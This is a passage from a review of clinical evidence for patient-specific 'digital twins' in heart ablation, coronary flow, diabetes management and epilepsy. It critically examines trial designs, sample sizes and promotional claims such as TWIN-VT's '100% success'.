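For some treatments, the comparison can come from an n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient switches between options in random order. To test whether her twin correctly predicts how the dose affects her glucose, a woman could eat the same dinner on many evenings and toss a coin each time to choose between two doses that her doctor considers safe.

The number of evenings needed depends on how much her glucose varies between identical dinners. If the standard deviation is 35 mg/dL and the twin predicts that one extra unit lowers her glucose by 20 mg/dL, she would need about 100 evenings for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. If the doses differed by two units, the predicted effect would be 40 mg/dL and about 24 evenings would be enough.

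The patient's condition has to stay stable throughout, and each treatment must act quickly and wear off before the next one starts. Insulin and some blood pressure drugs do this, but burning heart tissue is permanent. The results apply only to treatments similar to those the patient tried.

Switches that happen in ordinary care are much weaker evidence, because they usually happen for a reason. If a doctor raises a dose after a bad week, the next week may be better anyway. Cornish and colleagues point out that even an interventionally correct twin can make wrong predictions for patients whose doctors chose their earlier treatments using information the twin lacks, because those choices are a clue to the patient's condition.

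### Reporting the result

Farzi and colleagues propose judging each claim about a twin separately as pass, fail or indeterminate. A claim fails if it fails any mandatory check, however good the other results are, and it is indeterminate if evidence is missing. They also warn against counting the same evidence twice. For example, a simulator's agreement with the twin isn't independent support if the developers fitted the simulator to the patients they later use to evaluate the twin.

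The scheme is new, and it depends on assessors setting sensible thresholds in advance. But it separates claims that developers often treat as one. The physiology-guided networks in the diabetes study could probably pass a test of the claim that more insulin lowers predicted glucose on average, but the result would be indeterminate for the claim that a particular patient should take 8 units instead of 6.

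## Clinical evidence in heart disease

Doctors have used computer models of individual hearts to treat patients with ventricular tachycardia, narrowed coronary arteries or atrial fibrillation. For each condition, at least one randomised trial has tested a tool that people call a digital twin, though these tools differ greatly in what they simulate.

### Ventricular tachycardia and ablation

A heart attack leaves a scar that doesn't conduct electricity, but thin strands of living muscle often survive inside it. Normally, the electrical wave behind each heartbeat spreads through the ventricles and dies out. A wave that enters one of these strands travels slowly, and by the time it comes out, the muscle around the scar may be ready to fire again. The wave can then travel round the scar and back into the strand repeatedly. The ventricles beat too fast to pump properly, and the patient may collapse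 or die. An implanted defibrillator can stop an episode with a shock but doesn't prevent the next one.

Ablation breaks the circuit by burning the strand, which cardiologists call the isthmus. The best way to find it is to trigger the arrhythmia and follow the wave with a catheter. Many patients' blood pressure falls too low during the arrhythmia for this, so cardiologists instead look for abnormal electrical signals in and around the scar while the heart beats at a safe rate, and burn where they find them.

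The results of ablation are often disappointing. Ventricular tachycardia came back in 31% to 48% of patients in recent large trials, according to *Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025). A longer trial, VANISH2, compared ablation with drugs in people who had survived a heart attack. Over a median of 4.3 years, 50.7% of the ablation group and 60.6% of the drug group died or had another serious episode (American College of Cardiology, *Efficacy and Safety of Catheter Ablation vs. Antiarrhythmic Drugs For Ventricular Tachycardia*, 2025).

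### How the Johns Hopkins model works

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University build a model of the patient's ventricles before the procedure and look for the isthmus there. Waight and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The patient has an MRI scan with a contrast dye that makes scar look bright. Each point in the image is between one and two millimetres across.
2. The engineers outline the heart wall, and software sorts the muscle by brightness. Anything above 50% of the maximum is dense scar, 35% to 50% is border zone, and the rest is healthy.
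3. The software fills the wall with a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 mm apart, and adds the direction of the muscle fibres from a general rule.
4. Each kind of tissue gets its own electrical behaviour. Dense scar conducts nothing. Healthy muscle follows a published model of a human heart cell. Border-zone cells fire more weakly, take longer to recover and pass the signal on less easily.
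5. The engineers stimulate the model from seven places in the left ventricle, with six regular beats and then a few early ones. If the wave starts circling, they have found an arrhythmia that this heart could sustain.
6. They place virtual burns across the isthmus and stimulate the model again. The burns themselves can create new circuits, so the engineers repeat this until nothing they try starts an arrhythmia.

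Most of what determines the wave's behaviour comes from other hearts:

| Source | Inputs to the heart model |
|---|---|
| Measured in this patient | Shape of the ventricles, position of the scar and border zone |
| Fitted to this patient | None |
| Borrowed from elsewhere | Fibre directions, electrical behaviour of healthy and border-zone cells, brightness cut-offs, size and depth of each burn |

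Natalia Trayanova, who leads the work, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Digital 'Twin' for Individualized Cardiology* (2025) that the behaviour of heart cells is usually very hard to measure in a patient. The model also leaves out drugs, so two people with identical scars would have identical digital twins even if one took a drug that slows the electrical wave.

The main patient-specific input is therefore the scar map, and small errors in it matter. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* (2026) describes a method in which researchers build several models of each heart with the scar drawn differently, simulate circuits in all of them, and combine the results into a heat map of places to burn. When doctors had recorded a patient's arrhythmia, the researchers had to vary the scar to find the simulated circuit that best matched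 the ECG, so a single scar map could have led the cardiologist to target the wrong circuit.

### Comparing the model with the real heart

Waight and colleagues tested the Johns Hopkins model on patients at a London hospital. Only 18 of the 37 people they screened had scans clear enough to build a model from, partly because implanted defibrillators distort the image. This seriously limits the model's use, since most people who need this treatment have a defibrillator, although the scans improved as the staff gained experience.

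Cardiologists mapped and treated the 18 patients in the usual way without seeing the model's predictions. The researchers then laid the predictions over the catheter maps. The maps contained 26 zones where the electrical wave slowed sharply, and 21 of them (81%) lay within 5 mm of a predicted target.

That is encouraging, but the 5 mm allowance roughly triples the area of a typical target, so some of the matches are probably luck. The two maps were also about 4 mm apart on average after the researchers aligned them. A second comparison found a smaller difference. Within dense scar, 45.5% of the recordings at predicted sites were abnormal, compared with 32.2% elsewhere.

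Slow conduction and abnormal signals are only indirect signs of the isthmus. A second paper on the same 18 patients, *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025), compared the predictions with arrhythmias that the cardiologists triggered during the procedure. They triggered 43 arrhythmias and, in 16 of them, found a site with signals typical of the isthmus. Thirteen of those 16 sites were within 5 mm of a predicted target.

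The model also predicted many circuits that the cardiologists didn't find. It produced 92 arrhythmias, more than twice as many as the cardiologists did, with at least one in every patient, including three in whom the cardiologists couldn't trigger this type of arrhythmia. The researchers divided each heart into 17 segments, 306 in all. Their accuracy figures imply that the model flagged 60 segments, of which 13 (about 22%) contained a confirmed isthmus. About 99% of the unflagged segments contained no confirmed isthmus.

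The other 47 segments might be false alarms, or they might contain circuits that the cardiologists missed. Waight and colleagues favour the second explanation because the model was stimulated from more places than is practical in a patient and can't become too unstable to map. General anaesthesia may also have suppressed some real arrhythmias. Both explanations fit the data. Burning these segments could help the patient if their circuits can cause arrhythmias, but would otherwise destroy living muscle without benefit.

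The same paper casts doubt on a common argument for these models, that they could help cardiologists burn less tissue. The predicted targets averaged 10.9 square centimetres per patient, while the cardiologists, working without them, burned an average of 11.5. The cardiologists burned only about half of the predicted area. In these patients, following the model would have meant burning a similar area of tissue in partly different places.

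### The TWIN-VT trial

The Johns Hopkins trial, TWIN-VT, was the first in which the model determined the ablation targets. The results appeared as a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration had limited the study to one hospital and ten participants, according to passages that Roth (2026) quotes in *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia*. All ten had previously had a heart attack, and the trial had no control group.

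At the end of the procedure, the doctors couldn't trigger the arrhythmia in any of the ten patients, and nobody had a complication. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), a summary of the letter for doctors, gives an average follow-up of about 13 months. Eight patients had no recurrence and no longer took drugs for their heart rhythm. The other two had early recurrences.

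Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* instead counts those two patients as successes because they had no further episodes after the healing period, and compares this 100% success rate with a long-term rate of 60% for ordinary ablation. Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used ‘Digital Twins’ of Patients’ Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats* repeats the 100% figure but adds that both episodes happened within a month and that the patients' defibrillators ended them. Both patients were still taking rhythm drugs, at reduced doses.

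An episode that a defibrillator has to end counts as a recurrence, so the recurrence rate is two in ten. Episodes in the first weeks could arguably be excluded, since fresh burns can irritate the heart before they heal. VANISH2, for example, counted events only from 14 days after randomisation. But a fair comparison would apply the same rule to ordinary ablation, and the 60% figure comes from other studies with different rules and lengths of follow-up.

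The trial's main endpoint was probably whether doctors could still trigger the arrhythmia. trials.co's *Ablation at Virtual-hEart pRedicted Targets for VT (AVERT-VT)* (2018) reproduces a registration that seems to be for the same trial under an earlier name, with the same hospital and lead cardiologist. The registration planned for 30 patients and lists that test as the primary outcome and a year without arrhythmia as a secondary one. The test is convenient because its result is available before the patient wakes up, but the London and Johns Hopkins researchers themselves write in a later paper that how well it predicts long-term recurrence remains uncertain.

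### What ten patients can establish

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in ten patients is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. A similar calculation gives a range for the recurrences:

| Result in TWIN-VT | Patients | Compatible true rate (95%) |
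|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia still triggerable afterwards | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Complication of the procedure | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Any recurrence | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

The upper limits in the first two rows are one-sided, and the recurrence range is two-sided.

Ordinary ablation could easily have produced the first result. In the London study, the cardiologists worked without the model's advice and succeeded by the same test in 14 of the 15 patients whose scars came from coronary disease. At that rate, they would succeed in 10 out of 10 patients about half the time.

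Two recurrences in ten patients would also be unremarkable with ordinary ablation. If ordinary ablation fails in 40% of patients, a group of ten would have two or fewer recurrences about one time in six, and none about one time in 170. Most of the statistical case for the model's superiority therefore depends on excluding two episodes that occurred in the first month.

The safety result is even weaker, because if 3% of patients had a major complication, about three-quarters of ten-patient groups would have none.

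The reported time saving is harder to dismiss. Smithsonian magazine says that the procedure took about 30 minutes instead of the usual three hours. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the obvious explanation is that the cardiologists went straight to the model's targets instead of searching for their own. But the 30 minutes don't include building the model, which takes hours of computing. The Johns Hopkins team has since trained a neural network that predicts in a few seconds how the electrical wave spreads, and tested it on 1,000 heart models.

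TWIN-VT shows that a cardiologist can follow the model's targets without obvious serious harm to patients, which is what a first trial of ten people is meant to establish. It doesn't show that the model works better than a good cardiologist. The team plans a larger trial with other hospitals.

### A randomised trial of a simpler map

The best controlled evidence in ventricular tachycardia comes from InEurHeart, a European trial published in the *European Heart Journal* in February 2026. It randomly assigned 113 people with a past heart attack, at 14 centres in four countries, to ordinary ablation or to ablation guided by a CT scan. IHU Liryc (2026), the French heart institute whose researchers led the trial, describes the CT-based tool as a "digital twin" of the heart. InHeart, a spin-off of the institute, makes the tool.

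| | CT-guided | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of procedure | 120 minutes | 149 minutes |
| No recurrence at one year | 77% | 67% |
| Major complications | 1.8% | 3.5% |

*Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart Study)*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, lists procedure length as the primary endpoint. The trial succeeded on this measure, shortening procedures by 19%. IHU Liryc also reports a 28% saving among patients whose treatment followed the plan. That figure deserves less weight, because excluding patients whose treatment departed from the plan can undo the balance that randomisation creates. The cardiologists also knew which method they were using, which could have affected how quickly they worked.

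The difference in recurrence is much less certain. With 56 patients in one group and 57 in the other, its standard error is roughly

√(0.77 × 0.23/56 + 0.67 × 0.33/57) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the ten-point difference therefore runs from about 6 points worse to 26 points better. A trial would need about 310 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. The complication rates correspond to one patient in one group and two in the other, so they say almost nothing about which method is safer.

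IHU Liryc also reports that arrhythmia episodes fell by 90% in the CT group. This is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for the other group, because ordinary ablation also reduces episodes.

The tool doesn't seem to have simulated the heart's electricity. The registration describes "an image-based 3D heart model including detailed anatomy and primary ablation targets". ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart)* likewise says that the strategy identifies targets from the CT scan. Neither of these sources nor IHU Liryc mentions a simulated wave, a virtual burn or a prediction of what would happen afterwards. In this report's terms, the tool is a personalised digital model, a detailed map with suggested targets marked. It may well be useful, and InEurHeart is evidence for good maps, but the trial isn't evidence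 that simulating a patient's heart improves treatment.

### Does the simulation add anything to the map?

If a map alone shortens the procedure, simulating the electrical wave must add some further benefit to justify the extra work. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2026) examined this in the same 18 patients in *Comparison of Combined Anatomical and Functional Modelling with Purely Anatomical Assessment*. They used commercial software to find channels of border zone running through each patient's scar, which picks targets from anatomy alone, and compared those channels with the targets from the full model. Both methods used the same MRI scans and brightness cut-offs, and both marked about 10 square centimetres per patient.

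| | Scar map alone | With electrical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-conduction zones found | 14 of 26 | 21 of 26 |
| Isthmus signals found | 8 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Abnormal recordings found | 25% | 51% |
| Normal recordings correctly left out | 71% | 70% |

The simulation found more on every measure without marking much more normal tissue. It found all eight isthmus signals that the map found, plus five others. One reason is that a channel can look passable on a scan but be unable to sustain a circuit at the wave's speed.

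Part of the simulation's advantage in the first two rows may come from the number and size of its targets. It produced about five small targets per patient, while the map produced about two large ones, and a 5 mm allowance adds more area around many small targets than around a few large ones. If we treat each target as a rectangle of average size, the allowance brings the total to about 31 square centimetres per patient for the simulation and 23 for the map, so the area that counted as a hit was about a third larger for the simulation. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the difference in abnormal recordings doesn't depend on the allowance in the same way.

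The developers of the simulation made this comparison in 18 patients, and the result concerns electrical signals, not recurrences. It is still the most direct evidence that the simulation contributes something. The natural next step would be a randomised trial in which every patient has the scan and the map, but only half have targets from the simulation.

### Blood flow in the coronary arteries

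The most established heart model simulates blood flow rather than electrical activity. When a scan shows a narrowed coronary artery, the doctor needs to know whether the narrowing restricts the blood supply. The standard measure is fractional flow reserve, the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, measured while a drug increases blood flow. Pressures of 100 mmHg before the narrowing and 75 mmHg beyond it give a ratio of 0.75. Cardiologists generally regard 0.80 or less as a sign that a stent might help.

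To measure this ratio, a doctor threads a wire into the artery. The simulation instead takes the shape of the arteries from a CT scan and calculates the pressures from the equations of fluid flow. The scan doesn't show how strongly the tiny vessels further downstream resist the flow, so the software estimates this resistance from other information.

*Digital twins for cardiac electrophysiology* (2024) calls this one of the most established clinical uses of digital twins. Researchers have checked the calculation against wire measurements in many studies and tested its use in randomised trials. Regulators in Europe and the United States have cleared it, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends it as cost-effective.

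This head start exists partly because a predicted pressure ratio is easy to check. A doctor can measure the true ratio in the same patient on the same day, so developers could compare many predictions with measurements. Doctors can't check a predicted ablation target as directly. They have to wait to see whether the arrhythmia returns, and if it doesn't, they still can't tell which of the burns was responsible.

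In its basic form, the calculation also only estimates the patient's present condition and doesn't predict what a stent would do. A correct pressure ratio doesn't by itself benefit the patient, so the randomised trials matter more here than the accuracy studies.

### Atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, disordered electrical waves make the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating. The usual ablation burns a ring around the veins that enter the left upper chamber from the lungs, because stray signals often start in those veins. When the condition is persistent, this often isn't enough, and cardiologists disagree about where else to burn.

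For atrial fibrillation, too, a model lets doctors try different burns before treating the patient. *Anti- and pro-fibrillatory effects of pulmonary vein isolation gaps* describes a model, built by researchers in South Korea, that combines the shape of the patient's left atrium with a published model of a human atrial cell. The researchers start a simulated fibrillation and apply different burns to see which ones stop it. In models of 50 patients, they varied the width and position of the ring of burns and the number of gaps left in it. The study compared treatments only in the models, not in the patients.

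At least one randomised trial has tested this kind of planning. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2025) reports that a multicentre study in persistent atrial fibrillation showed that virtual ablation was feasible and could predict the most effective set of burns. Showing feasibility is much easier than showing fewer relapses, and the burns that work best in the model may not work best in the patient. ScienceAlert's *Digital Twin of a Patient's Heart Helped Doctors Treat a Deadly Rhythm* (2026) reports that the Johns Hopkins team has also begun a trial in atrial fibrillation.

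*A paradigm shift toward full-cycle management of atrial fibrillation* (2026) goes further and describes these technologies as already partly embedded in clinical workflows. Its examples are mostly simulations, such as a study of gaps in the ring and a model of where clots might form. They show what a model could be used for, but not that models are used in routine care.

### Which of these are twins?

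None of the four tools clearly meets the strict definition, because each predicts from data collected before treatment and has no routine process for updating its model with data collected afterward.

| Tool | Taken from the patient | What it simulates | Tests a treatment virtually? | Controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins ventricle model | Heart shape and scar, from MRI | Electrical wave | Yes | None yet |
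| InEurHeart map | Anatomy and scar, from CT | Apparently nothing | No | Randomised trial, 113 patients |
| Coronary flow model | Artery shape, from CT | Blood flow | Not in its basic form | Several randomised trials |
| Atrial fibrillation model | Shape of the left atrium | Electrical wave | Yes | Randomised feasibility study |

The Johns Hopkins model comes closest in one respect, since it predicts how the heart will behave after each set of burns and revises the plan accordingly. But these revisions are based on virtual burns, so the model isn't updated if a real burn is shallower than planned.

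The two tools with the strongest trial evidence also predict the least about treatment. Most other heart models have no trial evidence. Only four of the 42 studies in the 2026 cardiology review by Sarani Rad, Bitaraf and colleagues linked the use of a model to patient outcomes.

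## Clinical evidence in diabetes

A digital twin is easier to keep up to date in diabetes than in heart disease. A glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes, and more than 1.4 million people use one with automated insulin delivery, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026). Physiologists also understand fairly well how food raises glucose and how insulin lowers it. Patients adjust their treatment several times a day, so a wrong prediction usually becomes obvious within hours, and the software can correct the twin before the next meal.

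These advantages apply mainly to type 1 diabetes. In type 2, the body still makes insulin but responds poorly to it, and treatment relies mostly on diet, exercise and drugs whose effects build up over months. Each type has one main randomised trial of a twin, and the two trials test very different things.

### The University of Virginia trial

In automated insulin delivery (the artificial pancreas), an algorithm uses sensor readings to adjust the dose from an insulin pump, but the user still has to enter meals and choose settings such as the carbohydrate ratio and the background insulin rate. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* reports that most users improve at first and then level off at 70% to 75%. The Virginia researchers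 suspect that users don't adapt well to how the system behaves.

Kovatchev, Colmegna and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery*, tested a twin designed to get people past this plateau. Seventy-two people with type 1 diabetes completed the six-month study. Software sent the data from each person's insulin system to the cloud, fitted a twin to that person, and optimised the system's settings every two weeks. Users could also replay their data in the twin with different settings. For example, someone whose glucose fell to 60 mg/dL at 3 a.m. could replay the night with less background insulin and see whether the fall would have been smaller.

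Unlike the heart models, this is a digital twin in the strict sense.

Time in range rose from 72% to 77%, which is about 72 more minutes a day. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. It reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months.

These figures look like a simple before-and-after change, but the design was better than that. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) in a Closed-Loop System (ABC-WIT)* gives the plan. Everyone used the twin, and chance decided only the order:

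| | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Insulin system alone, 2 weeks | Information added, 4 weeks | Information and twin added, 16 weeks |
| Group 2 | Information and twin added, 16 weeks | Information only, 4 weeks | Insulin system alone, 2 weeks |

The information consisted of graphs and summaries of the user's glucose and risks, with no simulation. Both groups used the twin, so the trial can't compare it with a control group. The registered main outcome, as reproduced by Syfrah (2022), instead compares time in range during the last four weeks with the twin to time in range during the two weeks with the insulin system alone.

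Reversing the order for half the participants reduces the bias from any gradual improvement unrelated to the twin. Suppose everyone's time in range was already rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. In group 1, the twin period comes second and the midpoints of the two periods are 19 weeks apart, so the comparison would overstate the twin's effect by 1.9 points. In group 2, the twin period comes first and the midpoints are seven weeks apart, so the comparison would understate the effect by 0.7 points. Averaged over two equal groups, the overstatement would be 0.6 points. A steady drift would have to be more than eight times as fast to explain the whole five-point gain.

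The twin's effect may also have carried over. People in group 2 finished on the insulin system alone after 16 weeks with the twin, and they may have kept their improved settings or remembered what they had learned. If so, the measured gain is smaller than the true one.

The change in HbA1c is weaker evidence. Two weeks on the insulin system alone is too short to give a separate HbA1c result, so the fall from 6.8% to 6.6% is probably a before-and-after change. HbA1c is also not among the registered outcomes.

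The participants also knew when they were using the twin, and may have paid more attention to their diabetes during those weeks. They all attended one centre, at the university that developed the insulin system, and already had good glucose control. The trial excluded anyone who had recently had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose. People with poorer control have more room to improve, but they may also be less willing to upload data and try out settings.

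### Better settings or better-informed users?

The trial can't show whether the gain came from the new settings every two weeks or from the users' own experiments, because participants had both at the same time. The information was the only part the trial tested separately, and it had no additional effect.

The team's earlier pilot study also can't isolate the effect of the adjusted settings or the simulator, because both groups had them. Only one group had the information as well, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control (ABC) of Automated Insulin Delivery*. *Adaptive Biobehavioral Control* (2024) reports that, among the 30 people who completed the pilot, time in range was 74.6% with the information and 73.8% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. The pilot mainly tested safety, and nobody had a severe episode of low glucose.

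Even so, some descriptions of the main trial credit users with the increase in time in range. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of the psychological side of diabetes technology, attributes it to adjustments that people made after trying out scenarios. Kovatchev also emphasised collaboration between people and machines in a keynote lecture in March 2026. The users' adjustments may have caused the increase, but the result would look the same if nobody had opened the simulator and the new settings had caused all of it.

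The trial also doesn't show that the twin's predictions were accurate. Settings can improve for simpler reasons, such as someone reviewing them every two weeks instead of every few months. The researchers could check the predictions by comparing the time in range the twin forecast for each new group of settings with the time in range the person then achieved.

In the same lecture, Kovatchev proposed moving from metabolic models to data-driven AI. A twin built on such AI would need its own trial, especially because some of the neural networks that Ibrahim and colleagues audited wrongly predicted that insulin raises glucose.

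### Twin Health's programme for type 2 diabetes

The largest effect in any trial of a product called a digital twin comes from a programme sold by the American company Twin Health. *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues, *NEJM Catalyst*, September 2025) reports a trial at Cleveland Clinic that randomly assigned 100 people to the programme and 50 to usual care. Participants knew which group they were in.

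In the programme, software predicts how each patient's glucose will respond to particular foods. In TechTarget's *How digital twin tech could boost type 2 diabetes outcomes*, the company's chief medical officer gives the example of a patient who photographs a burrito bowl. The app rates it orange, between green (recommended) and red (discouraged), and shows the predicted glucose curve. It may also suggest a smaller portion or a walk afterwards. *Personalized nutrition in type 2 diabetes remission* says that the company regularly compares predictions with sensor readings and periodically retrains the model. That makes it a plausible twin, although the technology is proprietary and outsiders can't easily inspect it.

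The participants had a median age of 58.5 and had lived with diabetes for about nine years. Their starting HbA1c was 7.2%, which is only moderately high. The main target was to have an HbA1c below 6.5% after a year while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes.

| After 12 months | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 71.0% | 2.4% |
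| Had kept to the target for at least 90 days | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Average change in HbA1c | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Average change in weight | −8.6% | −4.6% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. The 95% interval is 60% to 80% for the programme group's 71%, and 0.5% to 11.6% for the usual-care group's 2.4%. Twelve people dropped out of the programme, compared with two in usual care, but even if all 12 had missed the target, about 60% of the programme group would still have reached it.

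The gap between 71% and 2.4% exaggerates the difference in glucose control, because a patient can reach the target only if someone stops their other drugs. Clinicians in the programme supervised medication changes, including stopping drugs, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes in Patients*. Twin Health states that the control group received standard care without any "study-directed influence". A family doctor has little reason to stop a drug that is working, and a control patient with an HbA1c of 6.2% on such a drug would count as missing the target.

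Some participants may have needed little more than a change of prescription to reach the trial's target. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment* shows that people with an HbA1c already below 6.5% could join if they were taking a glucose-lowering drug. If their HbA1c stayed below 6.5% after clinicians stopped that drug, they would have met the target without any improvement in glucose.

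The changes in HbA1c and weight are fairer measures, and they are impressive. The share of the programme group taking GLP-1 drugs, which lower both glucose and weight, fell from 41% to 6%, and the share taking insulin fell from 24% to 13%. Stopping these drugs would normally raise glucose, yet average HbA1c fell by a percentage point more than in usual care.

However, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many people reached the target with no glucose-lowering drug at all, not even metformin. In its list of results, Twin Health leaves out the metformin exception and says that the 71% "effectively healed their metabolisms", which the trial doesn't show.

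Taking fewer drugs isn't always better. Kevin Pantalone, who led the trial, told TechTarget that he wasn't arguing against GLP-1 drugs, particularly for people who also take them for another condition such as kidney disease.

Halsey (2025), in *Use of Digital Twin Technology Enabled Significant HbA1c Reduction and Medication Tapering*, notes that the trial took place at one health centre in Ohio, which may limit how widely the results apply. Twin Health's chief medical officer is one of the paper's authors. The trial plan let control patients switch to the programme after the first year, so a second year can't provide a clean randomised comparison.

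### Which part of the programme worked?

The programme group received devices, coaching and exercise targets as well as predictions. Cleveland Clinic lists the devices as a glucose sensor, a smart watch, scales and a blood pressure meter. Health coaches exchanged daily messages with participants for the first ten days and then as needed, and held video calls throughout the year. The app set a daily target of 5,000 steps, later 7,000 or more, and encouraged strength training three times a week.

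Almost any of these could lower glucose without a twin. A person who sees their glucose jump after a bowl of rice may eat less rice next time, and a person whose coach asks about yesterday's walk is more likely to walk today. Many of the app's ratings would probably be the same for everybody. Sugary drinks, for example, raise glucose in nearly all people with diabetes.

The trial therefore tests the whole programme. That is reasonable for an employer or insurer deciding whether to buy it, although comparing it with a coaching programme without a twin would be more useful than comparing it with usual care. The trial is poor evidence that modelling each patient's metabolism improves treatment, and it can't show whether the app would work without the coaches.

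A trial of a different app suggests that food predictions with less support have smaller effects. *Effects of a personalized nutrition program on cardiometabolic health* assigned 347 American adults to general dietary advice or to 18 weeks of food scores based partly on their own glucose and blood-fat responses. The main outcomes were triglycerides (a blood fat), which fell slightly more with the scores, by 0.13 mmol/L, and LDL cholesterol, which didn't change significantly. Weight and HbA1c also improved. But the participants were broadly representative of the general population, so they had less room to improve than patients with diabetes. The two groups also received different kinds of support, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions either.

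### Trials that would isolate the twin

To measure what the twin contributes, researchers need to give both groups everything except the part they want to test.

| Question | Both groups receive | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do personal food predictions help? | Sensors, app, coaching and the same rules for stopping drugs | Food ratings from the patient's own twin, or from an average patient |
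| Does a twin choose better pump settings? | New settings every two weeks | Settings from the twin, or from a clinician or simple formula |
| Do users' own experiments help? | New settings from the twin every two weeks | Access to the simulator, or no access |

In the food trial, the app would look the same in both groups, so neither the patients nor their coaches would need to know whose predictions they were seeing. This would remove the effect of expectations, which a comparison with usual care can't do. The average ratings should also be safe, because they would resemble ordinary dietary advice.

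Before starting such a trial, the developer could count how often the two sets of ratings disagree. If 95% of meals get the same colour whether the rating is based on the patient's own twin or on the average patient, personal predictions can affect only the other 5%, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Researchers could combine the pump trials by randomly assigning people to use the twin's settings, the simulator, both or neither. This would measure the effect of each part and show whether the simulator helps more when the settings are also changing.

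These trials would need many more people than a comparison with usual care, because one component usually has a smaller effect than the whole bundle. Suppose weight changes vary between people with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference in the Cleveland trial, researchers would need about 35 people per group. If personal predictions account for one of those four points, researchers would need about 565 per group to detect their effect. A company with a successful bundle has little commercial reason to pay for such a trial, so public funders may have to.

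### Smaller trials

Wang, Faruqui and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care*, tested daily text messages in 19 people with type 2 diabetes. A neural network predicted the next day's glucose and weight from food, steps and earlier measurements. A search program then looked for meals and activity predicted to give good results. A nurse reviewed every recommendation and penalized unsuitable ones, and the program used these penalties in its search.

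Over three months, the ten people who received messages lost an average of 5.87 pounds, and the nine who received none lost 3.57. Their glucose stayed stable. The researchers call their statistics exploratory, which is appropriate for so few people. They also selected participants with complete records, who were probably unusually conscientious.

As in Twin Health's trial, it is hard to attribute the results to the model, because only one group received a daily message and any sensible daily message might help. Wang and colleagues also tuned the model to four groups of patients, defined by diet and kidney disease, rather than to each individual. They acknowledge that it isn't a fully realised digital twin.

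Other trials have tested software that recommends insulin doses. Sun and colleagues present one of these, ADVICE4U, as an application of digital-twin concepts in type 1 diabetes. Its software bases recommendations on past glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. But software can also do this using fixed rules, without simulating the patient, so a good result in such a trial supports digital twins only if the software chose its recommendations by simulating the effects of different doses on the patient.

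Most digital twins for diabetes have not been tested in a trial. Sarani Rad and colleagues reviewed 28 diabetes studies and found that developers mostly validated their models on past data or in simulations, and rarely on data from outside the original study. Human oversight was also rare. The review covers work published up to April 2025, so it does not include either of the main trials described here.

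The clinical evidence in the review is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Its introduction cites seven early clinical and real-world studies that suggest benefits from digital twins, and Paramesh Shamanna is the first author of six. *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* (Shamanna, Erukulapati and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective study, has Twin Health staff among its authors. Several papers from one group that works with the company can help develop a product, but they can't replace a trial by researchers with no stake in the result.

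## Clinical evidence in epilepsy, cancer, intensive care and drug dosing

About a third of people with epilepsy keep having seizures despite taking drugs. Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the tissue where they begin, known as the epileptogenic zone. No single test shows where this zone is, so doctors infer its location from scans, symptoms and recordings, and they are often wrong. Only about 50% to 70% of patients become seizure-free after surgery, according to *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* (Avigdor, Ho and colleagues, 2026).

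### How the Virtual Epileptic Patient works

The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP), developed at Aix-Marseille University, is a model of one patient's whole brain that estimates where the seizures start. Wang, Woodman and colleagues, in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, describe how they build it:

1. An MRI scan gives the shape of the brain, and software divides it into 162 regions.
2. Another type of MRI scan tracks how water moves along nerve fibres. From this, software estimates how strongly each region connects to every other.
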